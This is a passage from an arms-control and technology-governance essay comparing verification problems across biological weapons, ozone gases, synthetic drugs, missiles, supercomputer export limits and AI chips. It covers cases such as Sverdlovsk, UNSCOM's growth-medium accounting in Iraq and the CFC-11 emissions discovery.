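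The matter remained open for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team to the city that year. Tissue samples kept by two local pathologists showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them. The team mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line.

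The evidence for the release came from bodies, weather records and a map. Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, though other specialists think it was more. If the team's estimate is even roughly right, no inventory at the laboratory could have revealed the loss.

British and American experts toured four sites of the Soviet organization Biopreparat in January 1991, after one of its senior scientists had defected to Britain in 1989. They left convinced that the program was offensive, but their hosts had a defensive explanation for everything they saw. Soviet experts visited American sites that December. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who took part and later defected, wrote that he saw no sign of an offensive program, but the official Soviet report claimed to have found one. Russia promised in 1992 to open its military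 biological sites but never did.

### Why the protocol failed

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could increase confidence.

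A rough calculation shows both the problem and the reason to combine measures. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 makes weapons, and that a particular check raises suspicion at 80% of weapons plants and 10% of honest ones. The chance that a suspicious plant makes weapons is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.8\%$$

If a plant looks suspicious on three independent checks of this quality, the chance that it is a weapons plant rises to about 34%. However, only about half of weapons plants would look suspicious on all three. The checks are also probably not independent, because a good cover story can satisfy more than one of them.

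The BWC Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. In March 1997 its text still had square brackets, which marked disputed points, around the duty to declare facilities, the deadline for doing so, the organization that would receive the declarations, and the word "verification".

By early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their biodefense programs, certain laboratories and some production plants. A new organization would visit a random selection of the declared sites and could investigate a suspected violation if a party asked.

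The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said further edits could not save it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a cheater, who could keep illegal work away from declared sites. He also argued that visits would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. The drug industry shared the worry about trade secrets, since a production strain or growth recipe can be very valuable and an inspector could learn a lot from a swab.

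Supporters of the draft argued that declarations would give governments something specific to question, though they did not claim that the draft would catch every violation. They said a state hiding a program would have to keep a false story consistent across records, staff and equipment for years. A military program on the Soviet scale would also need large plants and many people. Some added that negotiators had weakened the visits to satisfy the United States, which then criticized them as weak.

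Both sides could cite a story that *The New York Times* broke that September. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice, and had grown harmless bacteria in it. The project supported the American case that a small plant is hard to find. But it was also the kind of activity that other countries would want to ask about, and the United States had not declared it.

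Mahley was probably right that the protocol could not have verified compliance the way the IAEA verifies a stock of plutonium, but it is less clear that this was the right test. Chemical weapons inspectors can't prove that a country has no hidden weapons either, yet by questioning Syria they kept attention on the gaps in its declaration for more than a decade.

### The working group since 2022

The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any participating party can block its report. The parties have never formally ended the mandate of the earlier group that negotiated the failed protocol.

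The convention's support unit has only four staff members, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed raising this to seven. Parties are supposed to file annual returns about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has the authority to check them. CBW Events reported that the 117 returns received by December 2025 were a record for the sixth year in a row, but more than a third of the parties had sent nothing.

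The October 2025 draft mostly proposed more talks on verification. A new group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year to develop measures, including "possible legally-binding measures", and to study declarations, on-site checks and ways to investigate accusations. Unless the parties called a special conference sooner, the group would report to the review conference after next, which is due in 2032, 60 years after the convention opened for signature.

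Delegates have agreed on wording quickly by the standards of these talks. They had agreed on about half the draft when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events, and the parties added an extra session in February 2026. By the end of August, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text in formal or informal meetings, including almost all the points on what the verification group may discuss. All of this is provisional until they adopt the whole report.

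Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections at earlier sessions. In August the United States also questioned the references to legally binding measures. Governments have also long disagreed about trade. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

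The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treated this as a political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was much more skeptical. Software could help analysts compare trade records, publications and satellite images, but it would not supply a quantity to check them against. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses a separate idea, an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, as disconnected from reality.

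### The missing growth medium in Iraq

UN inspectors came closer in Iraq than anywhere else to a material account for biological weapons. After the 1991 war, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. For four years Iraq maintained that it had done only a little biological research.

Instead of trying to count bacteria, the inspectors counted their food. Bacteria grow in a medium, a mixture of nutrients that laboratories usually buy as a powder. The powder doesn't multiply, and growing bacteria use it up. Early in 1995, records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 metric tons of it in the late 1980s, supposedly for hospitals to diagnose infections. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough for

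$$\frac{39{,}000}{200} = 195 \text{ years}$$

although the powder keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also come in large drums, while hospital laboratories prefer small jars because the powder spoils once someone opens the container.

The inspectors found only about 22 tons. Iraq said it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991. UNSCOM did not accept this and told the Security Council so in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, mainly at Al Hakam, a site it had declared as an animal feed plant. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads.

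The method worked because Iraq had bought the medium abroad, from companies that kept invoices, and had almost no legitimate demand for it. The missing 17 tons were more than 80 times what Iraqi hospitals used in a year. UNSCOM also had powers that no treaty inspectorate has. It could go anywhere, question officials repeatedly and ask other governments for their companies' sales records. Iraq was also under sanctions that it badly wanted lifted.

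In a country with a large drug and food industry, the same loss would fall within the margin of error. Suppose its companies use 1,000 tons of medium a year and inspectors can account for it to within 2%. The uncertainty is then 20 tons, more than the total missing in Iraq. Such a country can also make its own medium, which leaves no import records. Viruses need living cells, so they don't grow in this kind of medium.

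The Iraqi account also misled people later. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration had left out about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, and noted how much anthrax it could produce. After the American-led invasion, investigators found no biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. The inspectors had been right about the gap both times, but by 2003 it reflected bad records and old concealment, not an active weapons program.

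### Lists of germs and counts of laboratories

Governments do keep lists of dangerous germs for narrower purposes. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, lists pathogens and equipment for which its members agree to require export licences. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register, vet their staff and keep an inventory.

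American rules on transfers date from the 1990s, after a man with white supremacist ties ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supply company. A list can stop that kind of purchase, but it does less to stop people with authorized access. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory. An inventory of vials would not have revealed the theft, because someone can take a trace from a vial, grow more and leave the vial in the freezer.

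Smallpox is the best case for such a list. Vaccination eliminated the disease from nature by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both. For a few decades, then, one pathogen came close to excludability. But in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus that does not cause smallpox, using DNA ordered from a company. Their work showed that locking up samples no longer guarantees that nobody else can obtain a virus.

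A weapons program may not need the most secure laboratories, although they look easier to count than germs. Only about 50 in the world operate at the highest containment level, where staff work in sealed suits or cabinets. They are large, expensive and hard to disguise, and parties to the convention already declare them in their annual returns. But containment is there to protect workers and neighbors, and germs grow without it. Scientists routinely handle anthrax bacteria at the level below, in far more numerous laboratories, and a secret program might accept more risk than a regulator would. High-containment laboratories also develop vaccines, so finding one shows little about its purpose.

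Even declaring laboratories causes political disputes. Russia wants the annual declarations under the convention to cover military laboratories abroad, a proposal aimed largely at American-supported work in former Soviet countries.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is easier to control than natural germs because many biologists buy it instead of making it. A customer sends a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and receives the molecule in the mail. Before filling the order, the company can run software that compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they need the DNA. The company can refuse the order, which gives governments some ability to deny access that they lack with natural germs.

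Screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders in the United States was mostly voluntary until November 2026. On 5 November the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

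NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening software, so officials can update the technical part without a new law. But NIST's duties depend on available funds, and a future administration can change the policy. The policy also doesn't cover companies and individuals without federal grants. Two bills in Congress would cover the rest of the American market.

Some biological weapons also don't require synthesis. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (quoted in 王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). A state that already holds a natural strain may not need to order synthetic DNA. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall,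 McQuade and colleagues (2026), similarly treats screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting, tracing and withstanding an attack.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so controls have to cover a much larger number of machines instead of a limited number of companies. The new policy requires that machines run only jobs authorized by verified screening software, with limited exceptions for offline use. This could work well for new machines, but according to Gronvall it does not apply to those that laboratories already own. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer a trade-in, and how fast the gap closes depends on how long the old machines last.

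AI protein design creates a different problem. Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, but a protein's danger depends on what it does, and AI tools can propose proteins that do a similar job with a less familiar sequence. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had tested several screening tools on tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, all generated on a computer. Some of the tools missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, the tools caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins for this test, so the share that would have worked is unknown. They restricted access to the details that could help someone get past the software.

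The developers fixed most of the problem in months, far faster than governments could amend a treaty, but they will have to keep making fixes as design tools improve. Google DeepMind has developed a possible aid, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in protein sequences that an AI tool generates. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, it is a proof of concept and does not impair the protein's function. It can help a DNA company only if the design tool's developer has chosen to use it.

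DNA companies sell across borders, so American rules leave much of the trade uncovered. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. That would spread screening without a treaty.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be caught about 72% of the time. A determined buyer would look for a weak supplier, so the funder also wants to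 keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are weak.

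## Controlled targets in ozone, drug, missile and computer rules

Germs fail nearly every condition for a stable target, so it is hard to tell from the troubles of the Biological Weapons Convention how much each condition matters on its own. The rules on ozone-destroying gases, synthetic drugs, ballistic missiles and fast computers are easier to learn from, because in each case one condition had the largest effect on the outcome.

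### Ozone: a gas that outsiders can measure

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and consumption of CFCs.

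The original text, which UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme) publishes, covers only the substances in its Annex A: five CFCs and three halons, which are gases for putting out fires. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government can work this out from the records of a few chemical plants and its customs service, without counting refrigerators. The protocol also weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys:

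$$C = \sum_i w_i\,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of gas $i$, and $P_i$, $M_i$ and $X_i$ are the tons produced, imported and exported. CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, has a weight of 1, and the strongest halon has a weight of 10. A country that makes 10,000 tons of CFC-11, imports 1,000 and exports 3,000 consumes 8,000 weighted tons. If it also makes 100 tons of that halon for its own use, the total rises to 9,000. Because the limit applies to the total for a group of gases, a country can choose which gases to cut first.

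The parties can tighten the limits on a listed gas by a decision called an adjustment, which binds every party after about six months without ratification. To add a new gas, they need an amendment, which applies only to states that ratify it. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that the parties used both methods at their 1990 and 1992 meetings. Some adjustments are small. In 1995 the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the article on HCFCs, a group of temporary substitutes for CFCs. The figure is the percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption that counts toward its HCFC allowance. A country that had consumed 100,000 tons of CFCs that year therefore lost 300 tons of its allowance.

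In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 they had agreed to phase them out completely by 1996 in industrial countries, and developing countries followed in 2010 with help from a common fund. The parties have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers. In 2022 the protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

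Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, the parties added HFCs to the protocol, and most countries must now cut them by 80% or more over several decades. This required an amendment because the gases were new to the treaty and caused a different harm. But the parties could reuse the reporting system, the trade rules and the formula, with new weights based on warming.

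Conditions favored the Montreal Protocol. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes existed or were close, and parties could refuse to trade in the gases with countries that had not joined. CFCs also mix into the air, where anyone with a good instrument can measure them, an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack.

This mattered when someone started making CFC-11 again. The gas stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, and one part per trillion of it in the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 metric tons. Scientists can therefore estimate the world's emissions from the concentration $c$ and how fast it changes:

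$$E \approx 24{,}000 \times \left(\frac{dc}{dt} + \frac{c}{52}\right) \text{ tons a year}$$

With no emissions, a concentration of 235 parts per trillion would fall by about 4.5 a year. In the decade before 2012 it fell by only about 2 a year, which implies emissions of roughly 60,000 tons a year. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators could account for most of those emissions.

After 2012 the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, although governments were reporting almost no production. Changes in air circulation might have explained part of the slowdown, but not all. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists using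 measurements from South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China increased enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The official accounts were incomplete, as Iraq's nuclear declarations had been, but here outsiders found the gap without entering the country. About five years passed before anyone published the finding, and there were too few stations to locate the rest of the increase. Still, the case shows that governments can keep a physical target up to date for decades if they can change its numbers quickly and check the result for themselves.

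### Drugs: a slightly different molecule

Drug treaties, like the chemical weapon schedules, list molecules, but the people trying to get around them are thousands of private sellers. The main lists belong to two United Nations conventions, of 1961 and 1971. The World Health Organization assesses a drug, and a commission of 53 governments votes, usually once a year, on whether to add it. A chemist who changes a few atoms in a listed drug may get one that has much the same effect but is on neither list.

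Fentanyl, a hospital painkiller about 100 times as strong as morphine, is easy to vary in this way. One of its first illegal variants, or analogues, appeared in California around 1979 and differed from fentanyl by one carbon atom and its hydrogens. In 1986 the United States passed a general law against analogues, which treats a substance as illegal if it is substantially similar to a listed drug in structure and effect and is meant for human consumption. Like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, this covers molecules nobody has made yet. But prosecutors have to prove the similarity, and chemists can disagree about what counts as similar.

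The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had recorded more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances of all kinds by the end of 2023, while the two conventions together list roughly 300 drugs. The office counted 618 of these new substances on the market in 2021, including 87 that had not been seen before. In 2022 it counted 566, including 44 not seen before. Even 44 is several times the number that the commission usually adds in a year.

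Governments have tried to catch up by banning whole families. In February 2018 the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned every substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. If a chemist had ten options for each of the five, the order would cover about

$$10^5 = 100{,}000$$

molecules at once. China adopted its own ban on the family in May 2019, and the United States made its ban permanent in July 2025.

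Class-wide bans probably reduced the supply of new fentanyl analogues. Congressional auditors found in 2021 that American police and laboratories had encountered previously unlisted analogues 7,058 times in 2016 and 2017, but 787 times in the next two years. However, American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022. Traffickers had gone back to fentanyl itself, which had been on the lists since the 1960s.

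Some sellers also switched to opioids outside the fentanyl family, such as nitazenes. Drug company chemists first made nitazenes in the 1950s, and some are stronger than fentanyl. They have a different chemical skeleton, so no definition based on fentanyl covers them. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. A broad definition can also cover harmless molecules. In 1985 the United States put a fentanyl relative called benzylfentanyl on its list of controlled drugs, then let the ban lapse after finding that the compound had no significant opioid effect.

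Controlling the ingredients seems more promising, because many analogues share them. In 2017 governments added two fentanyl precursors to the lists of a third convention, which covers drug ingredients. Producers began making those precursors from simpler chemicals, so governments added three more substances in 2022 and another two in 2024. As controls move back along the production route, they target chemicals that more recipes depend on. Those chemicals are also harder to separate from legal trade, because simpler chemicals tend to have more ordinary uses.

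The small amounts involved make this worse. About 2 milligrams of fentanyl can kill someone with no tolerance, so a kilogram contains half a million such doses. Drug lists fail mainly because no particular molecule is necessary for an opioid's effect, so sellers can design around whatever structure the law describes.

### Missiles: more warheads on each launcher

In the Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building new missile launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side could reach its cap only by retiring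 older launchers.

Launchers were easy to measure because a silo is a large concrete hole that takes months to build, and a missile submarine spends a long time in an open shipyard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that each side verified the agreement with satellites rather than inspectors and promised not to interfere with the other's checks.

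But Article IV, in the text that NTI reproduces, allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* noted that the agreement set no limit on warheads per missile. The United States was already deploying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to different targets.

By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and left one on each of the other 504. The number of warheads in its silos was then

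$$550 \times 3 + 504 \times 1 = 2{,}154$$

compared with 1,054 before MIRVs, in the same number of silos. Submarine missiles changed even more, since many now carried about ten warheads each.

The Pentagon's published totals for strategic warheads, which include bomber weapons, show what happened on both sides:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| September 1969 | 4,200 | 1,350 |
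| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | more than 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

From mid-1972 to 1981, the American total grew by more than half and the Soviet total almost tripled. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider the official figures too low for both countries. One reason is that the Pentagon did not want to reveal how many bombs its aircraft would carry in a war.

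MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each missile carries $w$ warheads and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy silo to be sure of destroying it. If the attack works and the enemy's missiles are still in their silos, each warhead used destroys $w/2$ warheads. Two warheads therefore destroy one if each missile carries a single warhead, but ten if each carries ten, as the largest Soviet missiles did. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* argued that multiple warheads were making the SALT approach obsolete because even equal numbers of missiles no longer protected either side from surprise attack.

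*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes a 1969 warning from Gerard Smith, the head of the U.S. arms control agency, that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs, partly to make up for the larger number of Soviet launchers. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles allowed would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

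Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, an American research institute, doubts this in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He argues that everyone involved knew what would follow, and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons. He also rejects the excuse that nobody could have verified a ban. A panel of advisers told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further flight tests without on-site inspections.

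A ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have had to come early, because satellites can photograph a silo but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in outline to allow each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers with MIRVs (multiple, independently targeted warheads). The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, counted every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads that its type had carried in tests. The START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections to check the numbers.

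The launcher freeze failed on constancy because the number of launchers needed to cause a given amount of destruction fell quickly. The two governments kept to the agreed limits on launchers while their engineers made each launcher more powerful. A rule that limits the number of units also needs either a limit on the power of each unit or a way to revise the permitted number as that power rises.

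### Computers: a speed limit that desktops passed

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of supercomputers to communist countries. A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, help design an aircraft or break codes. When desktop machines were thousands of times slower than supercomputers, speed was a reasonable way to tell the two apart.

The official measure was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, record how often American officials raised the limit above which an exporter needed a license. From 1996 the figures below are for civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China, Russia and India:

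| Decision | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit doubled about every 15 months because ordinary products kept reaching it. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

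A law passed in 1997 slowed these changes. Before raising the computer speed at which exporters had to notify the government of a planned sale, the President had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months. If computer speeds doubled every 15 months, they rose by about 30% during that time. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective, mainly because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000. One of GAO's examples was at a research center in India. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people worldwide had the skills to build clusters, although running one was harder than building it. MTOPS also depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast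 data moved between the processor and memory.

GAO also criticized how officials chose the limit. They set it at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected a widely sold machine to reach 26,000 early in 2001. A study for the government had found 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report to Congress in August 2000 discussed only 22 uses and did not assess how any of them would affect American security. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO again asked for better analysis after the limit rose to 190,000.

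Officials could also lose track of a computer once it had left the country. In the 1990s Russia evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, which it installed at a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial center in the same town. By January 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, including some that were no longer advanced enough to need a license.

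Three expert reviews in 2000 and 2001, including GAO's, recommended dropping MTOPS. One, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no measure of speed would work. Supporters replied that a flawed measure was better than none, and that officials could raise the limit as technology advanced. President Bill Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

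Governments changed the measure instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods, adopted a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old one rated cheap processors too highly, by as much as a factor of two, because it included short calculations that ordinary chips did for video and sound. The new formula counts only calculations on long, precise numbers, and gives extra weight to vector processors, the specialized kind in many supercomputers:

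$$\text{APP} = 0.9\,R_v + 0.3\,R_n$$

APP stands for adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. $R_v$ is the speed of the vector processors and $R_n$ is the speed of all other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The first limit was an APP of 0.75, so an exporter needed a license for a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, but for an ordinary cluster only above 2.5 trillion. Officials chose this limit partly because China had already built clusters from commercial parts.

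The rule also cleaned up numbers that officials had forgotten. A section on processing license applications still had a limit of 500 MTOPS, although officials had raised the main limit several times. A control related to terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel processor from 1985.

The new formula was better at picking out special machines, but ordinary ones kept catching up. The limit rose from 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), and from 29 to 70 in its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The 2023 limit was 93 times the 2006 limit, which means it doubled about every two and a half years. The 2023 rule explains that some large business servers were about to pass the old limit, and that the new one should leave room for "a few years' growth".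 The formula also measures AI chips poorly because they do much of their computing in short number formats that it ignores, so the current AI chip controls use other measures.

Limits on computer speed failed mainly on separability, because speeds that once marked a military machine became normal in offices. The slower machines still had military uses. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2002 a civilian buyer in China could import a computer almost 200 times as fast without a license. A limit that officials keep raising can keep the newest machines from a rival for a few years, but it cannot permanently withhold any particular level of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 2023 increase not to change the number of license applications, because it only kept pace with the market.

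## AI chips as the candidate for a controlled material

The Cold War computer controls limited the speed of a single machine, and ordinary machines soon reached that limit. Researchers who want to govern AI through its hardware propose counting chips instead. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips, far more than most businesses could use, running for weeks or months. A large enough collection might therefore stand out even after individual chips have become ordinary.

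Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument that most later proposals build on. They compare data, algorithms and compute as technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to share, and one person's copy leaves everyone else's intact. Compute comes from hardware, which they describe as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run fills a data center and draws a lot of electricity, a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and an auditor can add up chips and their speeds. They also note that a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips.

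These properties support measurability and excludability. The case for necessity rests on the importance of compute to the most capable models. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, puts this argument first. For separability, Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, which would separate dangerous from ordinary use by the amount of compute. They do not claim constancy. They expect better chips and algorithms to keep reducing the hardware a given capability needs, so controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does.

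### Chips, centrifuges and enriched uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Mines and mills turn ore into a uranium concentrate, which a plant then enriches to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them at several points.

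In this version of the analogy, chips take the place of uranium, but the researchers correct this in a footnote. The material in training is data, and the chip processes it without being transformed itself. They therefore compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant.

If a chip is like a centrifuge, then compute corresponds to separative work and the trained model's weights correspond to enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors count the uranium, whatever machine enriched it, but an AI inspectorate would have to count chips, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Rules that target equipment usually go out of date fastest, so comparing chips to centrifuges weakens the case for chips as a stable target.

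However, chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one. This concentration may not last, because, as they also point out, American export controls give China a reason to build a supply chain without American inputs. An authority that registered chips only at today's leading factories would miss any made elsewhere.

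They also point out that chips give off no radiation, so detectors at a port cannot find them the way they can nuclear material. They add that inspectors can infer less about the purpose of a capable model than about the purpose of highly enriched uranium.

The other possible targets in AI are worse than chips in most respects. Developers can copy data and algorithms as easily as weights. The United States created an export control category for weights in January 2025 but removed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. Governments could track leading AI researchers, but they cannot withhold what those researchers already know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit some research as well as large training runs, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find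 violations.

Chipmaking machines are the strongest alternative to AI chips as the controlled material. They are fewer and larger than chips, and withholding them from a country limits how many chips it can make. But controlling the machines does not affect chips that already exist, and the same machines also make chips for phones and cars. Machine controls are more useful as a supplement to chip controls, because an inspector who knows a factory's capacity can check the number of chips it reports.

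### An AI counterpart to the significant quantity

For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be enough chips to train a model above some compute threshold. If a run takes $C$ operations and each chip does $s$ useful operations a second, finishing it in $t$ days takes

$$n = \frac{C}{86{,}400 \times s \times t} \text{ chips}$$

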